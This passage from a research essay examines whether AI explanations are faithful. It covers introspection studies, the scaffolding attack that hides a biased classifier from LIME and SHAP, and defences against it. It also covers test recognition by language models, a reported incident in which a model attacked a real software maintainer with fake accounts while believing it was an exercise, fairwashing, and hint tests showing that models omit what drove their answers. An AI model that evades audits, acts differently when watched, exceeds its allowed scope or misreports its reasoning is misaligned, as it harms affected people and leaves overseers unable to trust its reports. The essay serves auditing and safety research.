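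Yona and Greenfeld's experiment with the espresso and the baboon suggests a test. Researchers could collect cases, like the one with the employee, in which two models answer the original question the same way but the altered question differently. A single generic explanation can't lead predictors to the right answer about both models. If predictors did much better in these cases with each model's own explanation than with the swapped one, the explanations would be specific where the models differ. A small advantage would suggest that they are mostly generic.

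Both interpretations are probably partly true. Which is closer to the truth hardly matters for predicting a model's routine decisions, but it matters much more for finding a fault that only one model has. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was valuable because it revealed a reliance on the word "Posting", which an explanation based on general knowledge of religion would not have included.

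### What models know about themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the advantage of a model's own explanations to privileged access, meaning information the model has about itself that outsiders can't get by observing its behaviour. The Gemma 3 models had this advantage without writing a separate reasoning trace, so it can't come only from rereading hidden reasoning. But a model doesn't need to examine itself to gain such an advantage, because the same weights shape its decisions and its explanations.

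Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access more directly. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt. If a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models were poor at this at first, so the researchers trained each one on thousands of examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt.

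After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the second character of a reply it would give works out the reply internally and then picks out that character.

This ability had limits that matter for explanations. When predicting a feature of a long reply, such as the tone of a film review, the models did no better than guessing the most common result. They also had no advantage in predicting whether pressure would sway them, such as whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

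*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily such tests can mislead. It re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own activations. The models had to sort sentences into two groups that the experimenters had defined using those activations. A simple classifier given only the words of each sentence did as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the larger group. The original results, like the edge detector's outlines, could have come from the input alone.

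*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model should describe its own state better than another model with the same outside information. In its experiment, models wrote a sentence and judged whether their temperature setting, which controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. Other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of language models, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'. This is only indirect evidence about explanations, because temperature affects how words are drawn from the network's predictions and isn't one of the network's reasons for an answer.

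Two studies that trained models to predict the causes of their own answers reached opposite conclusions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer and trained it to say whether its answer would change without the suggestion, and to what. It was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model of similar size trained on the same facts about Qwen. Without this training, Qwen scored 8.9%, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models can explain their answers this way.

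Another of their experiments suggests that the advantage comes from having similar internals, so a close relative of the model can share it. They trained several models to describe what particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. The older Llama 3 8B did this about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B generally did worse.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers more varied behaviour, most of it from real conversations with users. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks random numbers, apparently because the program's inputs were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other. With nearly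 24,000 training examples in each case, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

Li and colleagues had used the same pair of models, so the choice of models can't explain the conflict. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile and appear only in some settings. Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general habits from the training examples before inside information can help, and varied behaviour takes more examples to learn than a single kind of hint. Training on much larger sets of varied examples would help decide between these explanations. For overseers, a practical finding from the study is that Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, predicted the edits' effects about as well as the models trained to predict themselves.

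## How a biased classifier can fool LIME and SHAP, and whether rationales share the weakness

The failures described so far can occur even when everyone involved is honest. Slack and colleagues considered a classifier whose owner wants its explanations to be wrong. In their scenario, an organisation hopes to deploy a racially biased model for decisions about bail, parole or credit. Customers and regulators can run the model but can't look inside it, so they use LIME or SHAP to find out which features it relies on. They will probably reject the model if race ranks highest, so the organisation needs one that discriminates against real people but appears fair in the explanations these tools produce.

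### How the attack works

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of an input, and these copies often don't resemble real cases. When the features are numbers, LIME can add random noise to each one, so a defendant with two prior convictions might become one with 1.3. SHAP's copies are more realistic, but they can still contain odd combinations, such as a 20-year-old with a 50-year-old's criminal record.

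Slack and colleagues used a standard method to compress the features of real records and LIME's copies into two dimensions, then plotted both groups. Even in two dimensions, their distributions clearly differed. The organisation can therefore train a second classifier, the detector, to tell them apart. It needs only its own records and altered copies that it makes itself, since it knows which are which. Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees as their detector.

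The model that the organisation deploys, e, combines two others:

e(x) = f(x), if the detector takes x for a real case

e(x) = ψ(x), otherwise

Here f is the biased classifier and ψ is an innocent one. Wrapping f in this way is the scaffolding attack.

In Slack and colleagues' experiment on the COMPAS data, f rated African American defendants as high-risk and all others as low-risk. The innocent classifier used only a decoy, a random feature that the researchers had added to the records. When LIME explained f's rating of one defendant, race had a weight of −0.42 and the other features had weights of about zero.

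If a court uses e for the same defendant, the detector classifies the record as a real case, so f decides by race as before. When an auditor runs LIME on the decision, the detector identifies the noisy copies and passes them to ψ. For these copies, changing the decoy changes the output, but changing the defendant's race does not. LIME therefore gave race a weight of 0 and the decoy a weight of 0.42. These weights fit the sampled outputs quite accurately, but almost none of those outputs came from f, the rule that had decided the case.

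### Results on three datasets

The COMPAS data covers 6,172 defendants from one Florida county. Slack and colleagues also used Communities and Crime, with 1,994 American communities, and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants. They held back a tenth of each dataset for testing. The table shows how often the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place in the explanation.

| Dataset | Feature the biased rule used | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
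|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | Percentage of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | not tested |

With two decoys, ψ gave a positive answer when exactly one of them was positive. This worked well against LIME, which ranked the decoys in the top two places for nearly every case. It worked less well against SHAP because SHAP's attributions must add up to the input's score minus the average score.

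Suppose this difference is 0.50, and the detector misses enough of SHAP's copies for race to keep an attribution of 0.20. A single decoy gets the remaining 0.30 and ranks first. Two decoys that matter equally get 0.15 each, so race ranks first again.

The attack on SHAP also changed some of the decisions. The classifier built to fool LIME agreed with f on every real case, but the one built to fool SHAP agreed on only 91% of cases for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. They disagree when the detector misclassifies a real case as an altered copy and passes it to ψ. If ψ agrees with f half the time, as a coin toss would, 75% agreement suggests that the detector misclassified about half of the real communities. An organisation that hides its bias from SHAP may therefore have to apply its biased rule to fewer cases.

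Slack and colleagues then varied the detector's quality on the COMPAS data. They measured quality by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that are copies with the share of copies that get flagged, and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. LIME was hard to fool until the score reached about 0.8, after which it became very easy. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

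The attacker has to know roughly which tool the auditor will use. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The tool's settings mattered much less. Changing how LIME weights nearby copies of the input made no difference, and neither did replacing SHAP's 10 background points with 5 or 15.

These experiments were very simple. A real lender's model would probably combine gender with dozens of other features, and might use it only indirectly. The decoys in the first two datasets were also meaningless, and a regulator would not be reassured to learn that a random number decided who was high-risk. The German Credit experiment used a more realistic decoy, the loan payment as a percentage of income, which was already a feature in the data. An auditor would find that a sensible basis for a credit decision.

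### Defences

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes three of the defences that make the tools' copies harder to recognise. One version of SHAP draws replacement values from people similar to the applicant, and a method called EMaP keeps altered inputs close to the real data. A version of LIME lets experts write rules that exclude impossible cases, but it works only with features that have a fixed set of values. All three reduce the effect of the attack.

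Carmichael and Scheirer took a different approach and looked for answers that seem out of place. An auditor first collects real cases and runs the model on them. For any new input, the method finds the 15 most similar real cases and computes

s = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the distance to the neighbours that got the same answer as the new input, and d_other is the distance to those that got the opposite answer. If all 15 got the same answer, the score is 1. If the neighbours with the same answer are three units away and those with the opposite answer are one unit away, it is 0.25. A low score means that the model treated the new input differently from similar real cases, as a scaffolded classifier does when it switches rules.

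To check for an attack, the auditor subtracts the average score for the tool's altered copies from the average score for real cases. The table shows this gap. A larger gap is more suspicious.

| Dataset | LIME, honest model | LIME, attacked | SHAP, honest model | SHAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

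For SHAP, any cut-off between 0.00 and 0.12 caught every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME the cut-off had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. Over ten repetitions, the figures on either side of LIME's range had standard deviations of about 0.01, so an auditor using LIME could easily accuse an honest company or miss a dishonest one. LIME's copies are so unlike real cases that even an honest company's model produces strange-looking outputs for them.

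The auditor can also use the same scores to repair an explanation, by discarding the copies with suspicious answers, drawing new ones until there are enough, and then fitting the explanation as usual. On COMPAS, this brought race back as a leading feature for both tools. The repair was incomplete for LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where the sensitive feature ranked second more often, but not first more often.

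Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that realistic data may be expensive to collect, and that an auditor may have to pay for the many queries the tools make. They did not consider a company that uses the attack only some of the time, though other researchers had found that occasional use is harder to detect.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler method, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They first repeated the COMPAS experiment, with nearly identical results. The accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. In their replication, LIME alone began to fail at about the same point but collapsed faster, so the combined method improves on LIME mainly by declining more slowly.

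Multiplication also seems a risky way to combine the tools. If an attack fools LIME completely and SHAP not at all, LIME gives race a score of 0, so the product is 0 however high SHAP's score is. The decoy's product is low too, because SHAP scores it near 0. The explanation would look empty, which might alert a careful auditor but would not identify race. Showing the two sets of scores side by side would be more informative. Chauhan and colleagues also point out that their comparison with LIME and SHAP is not entirely fair, because they did not build a detector aimed at the combined method.

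### What the attack depends on

The scaffolding attack works only if the altered copies are recognisable and the explanation tool has no information about the model except its outputs on those copies. In Slack and colleagues' experiments, both tools still identified race when the detector was poor, which confirms that the copies must be recognisable.

The attack depends on the auditor's ignorance, because anyone who could read the program would see the switch between f and ψ. In the COMPAS experiment, f rated every African American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk, so an auditor with a list of real decisions could expose the pattern by counting them by race, without LIME. Real cases are harder, because groups can differ in legitimate ways and other features can stand in for race. Slack and colleagues cite work showing that, for this reason, bias is difficult to detect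 even in a fully transparent model.

Generating a rationale doesn't involve altered copies of the input, so a detector has nothing to detect. The literal attack therefore doesn't apply to rationales, and neither do the defences against it.

But this is not a reason to trust rationales more. LIME's explanation depends on how the model behaves, at least on the copies, and a dishonest company has to build a scaffold to break that connection. A rationale has no such connection built in. A reader who has only the text also has less evidence than LIME uses, because LIME compares thousands of the model's answers. A language model doesn't need a detector to identify requests for explanations, because they are normally in the prompt. In principle, a company could train a model to decide by gender but cite loan payments in its rationales. Models can also leave out what influenced them when there is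 no attacker, as the next section discusses.

An auditor can check a rationale against the model's behaviour, for example by submitting the same application with a different gender. But this check, like LIME and SHAP, relies on altered inputs, which the model may be able to recognise.

### Test questions that no real user would ask

Many tests of rationales use inputs that look artificial. Some insert random words into a sentence, and others let a language model rewrite the question freely. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises these methods because the altered questions can end up unlike anything in real data. When the paper applied one earlier method to records of breast cancer patients, the method produced medically inconsistent patients. The paper's own test avoided this problem by comparing real records.

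An unnatural question can make a test misleading even if the model isn't deceptive. A model given an impossible patient may use patterns that it never uses for real ones, which can make a faithful rationale for the real case look unfaithful. A model may also handle an odd case by following its stated reasons mechanically, which can make an unfaithful rationale look faithful.

Using real records removes only some of the signs that a prompt is a test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a prompt to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year "using 1994 U.S. census data". The person in the record is plausible, but almost nobody outside a research project would ask for that prediction. The random forest in the scaffolding attack had only the applicant's features to go on, but a language model reads the whole prompt, so it can detect a test from the task, the format or the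 surrounding conversation even when every fact is realistic.

### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 records of language model interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as conversations with the public and programming sessions. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the interaction seemed to arise naturally. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

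The researchers summarised the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older models.

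These figures depend on which questions the models are asked. A fixed set of questions that suited one model could lower another's AUROC by as much as 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately. The figures also depend on which model produced the record. In one comparison, every model rated work by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, whatever the task. What looks like test recognition may therefore partly be a response to writing style, and Li and colleagues adjusted for this only lightly.

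An AUROC of 0.89 shows that a model can often recognise a test when asked, but not that it considers the question while working on a task or behaves differently as a result. A scaffolded classifier always acts on its detector's output because its designer built it to. Researchers have to find out whether recognition affects a language model's behaviour.

Reasoning traces are one source of evidence about whether models recognise tests. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Models that write no reasoning trace mention that they might be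 in a test less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of the possibility.

Other researchers look at the activations inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of six models, and it separated test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. This result should be read with caution, because the two kinds of prompt differ in wording, and activations reflect wording whether or not the network represents that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments that provide stronger evidence. When researchers changed the activations associated with test awareness, the models' safety-related behaviour changed too.

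The problem already limits what evaluators are willing to conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside organisation that declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). The model had mentioned being tested so often that the organisation considered its results unreliable.

### When a model mistakes real people for part of a test

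A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had described the people involved as characters in the exercise. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

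*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, examined this behaviour in simulated versions of the incident. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for thinking not. In 90% of its responses it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The errors were one-sided, since the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real, a conclusion that would have required the model to stop.

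Järviniemi and colleagues then ran a broader test on eight models, using 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The later models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its reasoning traces. The researchers conclude that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

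A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. If it thinks its conduct is being examined, it may become more careful, and the test will underestimate how often it would misbehave in real use. If it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may decide that its actions can't hurt anyone, and the test will overestimate the danger. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. These figures alone don't show whether it would have done so against a target it believed was real.

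A model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is in one. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of the traffic from its staff's real use of a model, or about one in 130. A scaffolded classifier makes a similar mistake when its detector mistakes a real loan applicant for an altered copy. The classifier then applies its innocent rule to the applicant, whereas the model's mistake in AISI's incident had the opposite effect on the software maintainer.

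### Different answers to questions and tasks

In AISI's work, the closest parallel to the scaffolding attack is a mismatch between Mythos 5's answers and its actions, which did not involve recognising a test. Järviniemi and colleagues added evidence to the notes Mythos 5 was using to continue its exercise, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when allowed to carry on with the task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 additions.

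This is the same pattern as in a scaffolded classifier. An auditor who only questioned Mythos 5 would have got the innocent answer, while the model behaved differently when carrying out tasks. Nobody designed Mythos 5 to do this. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

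Six of the seven models the researchers compared this way often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and actions remained for three models. All these runs also took place in a simulator. But the gap for Mythos 5 is too large to dismiss, and it matters to anyone who asks a model for its reasons, because that request is itself a direct question and the model may answer it with standards it did not use in its decision.

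None of these studies measured whether a model's explanations change when its input looks like a test. Researchers could find out by giving a model the same decision to make in two settings, one that resembles a benchmark and one that resembles ordinary work, and comparing how often its rationales mention a known influence on the decision. They would have to confirm that the model's answer was the same in both settings, since the setting might affect that too.

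Until someone does this, AISI's advice on behaviour is a reasonable guide for rationales. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence, even if the model wrote that the situation was simulated. By the same reasoning, a misleading rationale in an artificial test should count against a model, and an accurate one should count for less if the model could tell that someone was checking.

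## Explanations that leave out what drove the answer

The scaffolding attack hides a biased rule by disguising the model. A company can also leave the model unchanged and look for an explanation that matches its decisions without mentioning the biased feature. Such explanations often exist because features in real data are correlated. If postcode nearly determines race, a rule based on postcode can reproduce most decisions made by a rule based on race.

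### A bail classifier that seemed to ignore race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can match every decision a model makes and still mislead. In their example, two features always equal each other, and users consider the first legitimate and the second off limits. The classifier uses only the second feature and outputs 1 when it is zero or more. The explanation applies the same rule to the first feature, so it has perfect fidelity, meaning that its output matches the classifier's on every input. It is still unfaithful, because faithfulness depends on what produced the outputs, and the classifier never uses the first feature.

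Real features rarely match so exactly, and Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out how much fidelity an acceptable explanation has to give up. Its error is at most

e₀ + 2e₁ + e₂

- e₀ is the error of the best explanation that may use any feature.
- e₁ is the share of cases in which the best model without the prohibited features disagrees with the original model.
- e₂ is the extra error from keeping the prohibited features out of an explanation of that second model.

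If these are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, an explanation that never mentions race can match at least 94.5% of the decisions of a model that uses race.

To find out whether such explanations fool people, Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a bail model should and should not use. Race and gender topped the list of features to exclude, while earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court topped the list to include. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and failures to appear. One of its rules labelled African American men as risky if they did not pay rent.

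They explained this classifier with a program that searches for short sets of if-then rules that imitate a model. They produced three explanations by deleting candidate rules that mentioned certain features and raising the scores of rules that mentioned others. Each of 41 students saw either one of these explanations or the classifier's actual rules, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

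| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the desired features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the desired features only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could be chance, but the gap between versions with and without race and gender is much too large to be. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, yet most of those who saw no mention of race still trusted the model. Fidelity scores would not have alerted them either, since the most misleading explanation scored only 0.7 points below the one that mentioned race.

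Six more students could ask the explanation program questions, for example about how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the classifier. Six people are too few to estimate a rate, but the likely reason so few trusted it is that a question about race makes the program include race in its answer.

### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for a flattering explanation. They use the title word for promoting the false impression that a company's models are fair. Their program, LaundryML, generates many short lists of rules and prefers those with a low value of

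(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the real model give different decisions. Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often they get the favourable decision. K is the number of rules, λ is the penalty for each one, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much a fair appearance counts. The company can then pick whichever list suits it.

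One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, with a gap of 0.13 between men and women. LaundryML found rules that matched 90.8% of the model's predictions but had a gap of 0.058. Another model predicted reoffending, with a racial gap of 0.17. LaundryML found rules with a gap of 0.080, but they matched only 74.8% of that model's predictions. An auditor who compared those rules with the model's real decisions would find that they disagreed on about a quarter of the defendants.

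Explaining one decision at a time was much easier. Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the income model. For each woman, it found rules that gave her the same result and had no gender gap among people like her. But the rules had to match only her own result, so even a rule that rejects everyone similar to her would meet both conditions. Because she sees only her own result, she can't tell whether the rules match the model's predictions for anyone else.

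An explanation can be true and still leave out what drove the decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income. That may be true, but the bank doesn't mention that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group.

### What this predicts for rationales

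LaundryML explicitly rewards explanations that look fair, through the parameter β. Training on human ratings may give language models a similar reward, since raters will probably prefer an explanation that doesn't mention an applicant's race. If several explanations fit the same decision, a model trained this way should tend to give the one raters find most acceptable, even if nobody intended it to mislead.

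Such a model should often omit something that changed its answer. That alone would be weak evidence of fairwashing, because any short explanation leaves things out. Stronger evidence would be the model omitting embarrassing influences, such as race or a wish to please the user, more often than harmless ones.

### Early hint tests

Researchers can detect omissions with a hint test because they planted the influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern and supported whichever answer they had picked.

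Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning traces of newer models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in the same work, when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### 9,154 trials on 11 models

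*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a larger test, run in December 2025, in which eleven models answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each question in the main experiment contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, either a tag marking that answer as verified or a statement that a user who is usually correct believed it. Under ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2, 32.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models were told that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, the overall rate was 21.8%, an increase that could be due to chance.

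The 20.7% is easy to misread because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product, despite a tag that marked "General Development Plan" as verified. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, but a faithful explanation did not need to mention the hint because it did not drive the answer.

Mehta's totals imply a more relevant figure. In the 3,819 trials without an explicit instruction to report hints, models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 382 times (10%). In some of these trials, the model would probably have made the same mistake without the hint, and so had no reason to mention it. Across the main experiment, models chose the hinted wrong answer 1,281 times and the other two wrong answers 1,075 times, or about 540 each. If errors would otherwise have spread evenly,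 about 40% of the hinted answers would have occurred without the hint.

After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of trials under ordinary instructions, the model said it had noticed hints. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out. The evidence doesn't support that, because being asked about hints could prompt a model to look for them, and it can find them by rereading the prompt. Mehta acknowledges that the wording may have inflated the figure.

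Mehta also told models to check for hints and report any they found. The models then mentioned the hint every time in the main experiment, but also appeared to report one in 68.2% of trials that contained none. The 68.2% figure may be too high because Mehta detected acknowledgements by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", which would count "I notice no hints" as a report of a hint.

The instruction also had a clearer drawback. Models followed misleading hints in 53.2% of trials instead of 29.5%, and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. These measurements don't depend on the word search, but Mehta did not match the questions between conditions. Asking a model to disclose its influences may therefore strengthen them.

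### Why the rates differ so much

DeepSeek-R1 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Trials counted | Grader | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hint changed the answer | Language model | 39% |
| Mehta | All | Word search | 32.3% |
| Young | Hint changed the answer | Language model | 74.8% |

Young counted only switches to the hinted answer, which removes most of the problems with Mehta's figure. Young suggests that DeepSeek-R1 did better than in Chen and colleagues' test because the new hints were more explicit, the grading was more lenient, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Given these differences, we can't tell from the two numbers whether the model became more likely to disclose what influenced its answers.

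Comparisons within Young's study are safer. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

### Do models hide the embarrassing hints?

If models chose their reasons for acceptability, they should be most reluctant to mention a hint that amounts to cheating. Young's results by type of hint show the reverse:

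| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |

Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A stolen answer key may be harder to leave out than a professor's opinion, and Young explicitly told the model to use the stolen answer. Developers may also have trained models to mention anything suspicious. The low rates for the last two hints fit the prediction better, since deferring to authority or sticking to an old answer is a poor reason to give, but those hints are also less striking.

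These figures describe reasoning traces, but training for acceptability should have more effect on the replies that raters read. By a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its traces and none of its replies.

Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a brief reply leaves out most of a long trace. A fairer test would compare how often replies omit the hint with how often they omit other considerations equally important in the trace. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who reads only GPT-OSS-120B's reply would not learn about the hint.

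### Omission and incompleteness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the model's reasoning correctly.

They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the traces omitted a hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the traces that omitted the hint. One test replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. Many of these traces passed, up to 60% for one model and type of hint. Another test alters the model to make it "unlearn" single steps of its reasoning. For some models, more than half of the traces this test could assess passed.

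Passing these tests shows that the text affected the answer, but not that it disclosed what mattered. Suppose a professor's suggestion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option C, and the argument leads it to choose C. Removing the argument would change the answer, so the trace would pass the three-dots test even though it never mentions the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava measured this route from hint to answer through the trace. Write p(question, trace) for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a particular question and trace. They calculated two effects, averaged over many questions:

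direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

The hinted trace is the one the model wrote when it could see the hint. Suppose the probability of the hinted option is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted trace, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.40 with only the hinted trace. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.30. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, although none of the traces mentioned the professor. So these traces did affect the answer, but they would still mislead a reader who wanted to know why the model had argued for that option.

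Their other main argument is that models often do mention the hint if given more chances. They sampled up to 128 traces per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention it:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled traces that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. This probability reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces for Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models and barely rose for hints in metadata or in the formatting of the options.

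Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint must rise with k if the model sometimes mentions it. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its traces would have a 0.89 probability of mentioning it at least once in 16. The flat curves could mean that the model almost never mentions those hints. Reading several traces can still reveal an influence that one trace omits, at least for some kinds of hint.

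Their automated judge was also poor at recognising mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the traces that did. These errors nearly cancel in the totals, because the true number of mentions would be about 1.16 times the number flagged. They matter more for the classification of individual traces, so Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

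Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They think a faithful explanation must include the causally important computations, though not every computation. A hint that reversed the answer is surely causally important. Calling the explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful does little to help an overseer who wants to know whether something improper decided a case.

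### When hints stop working

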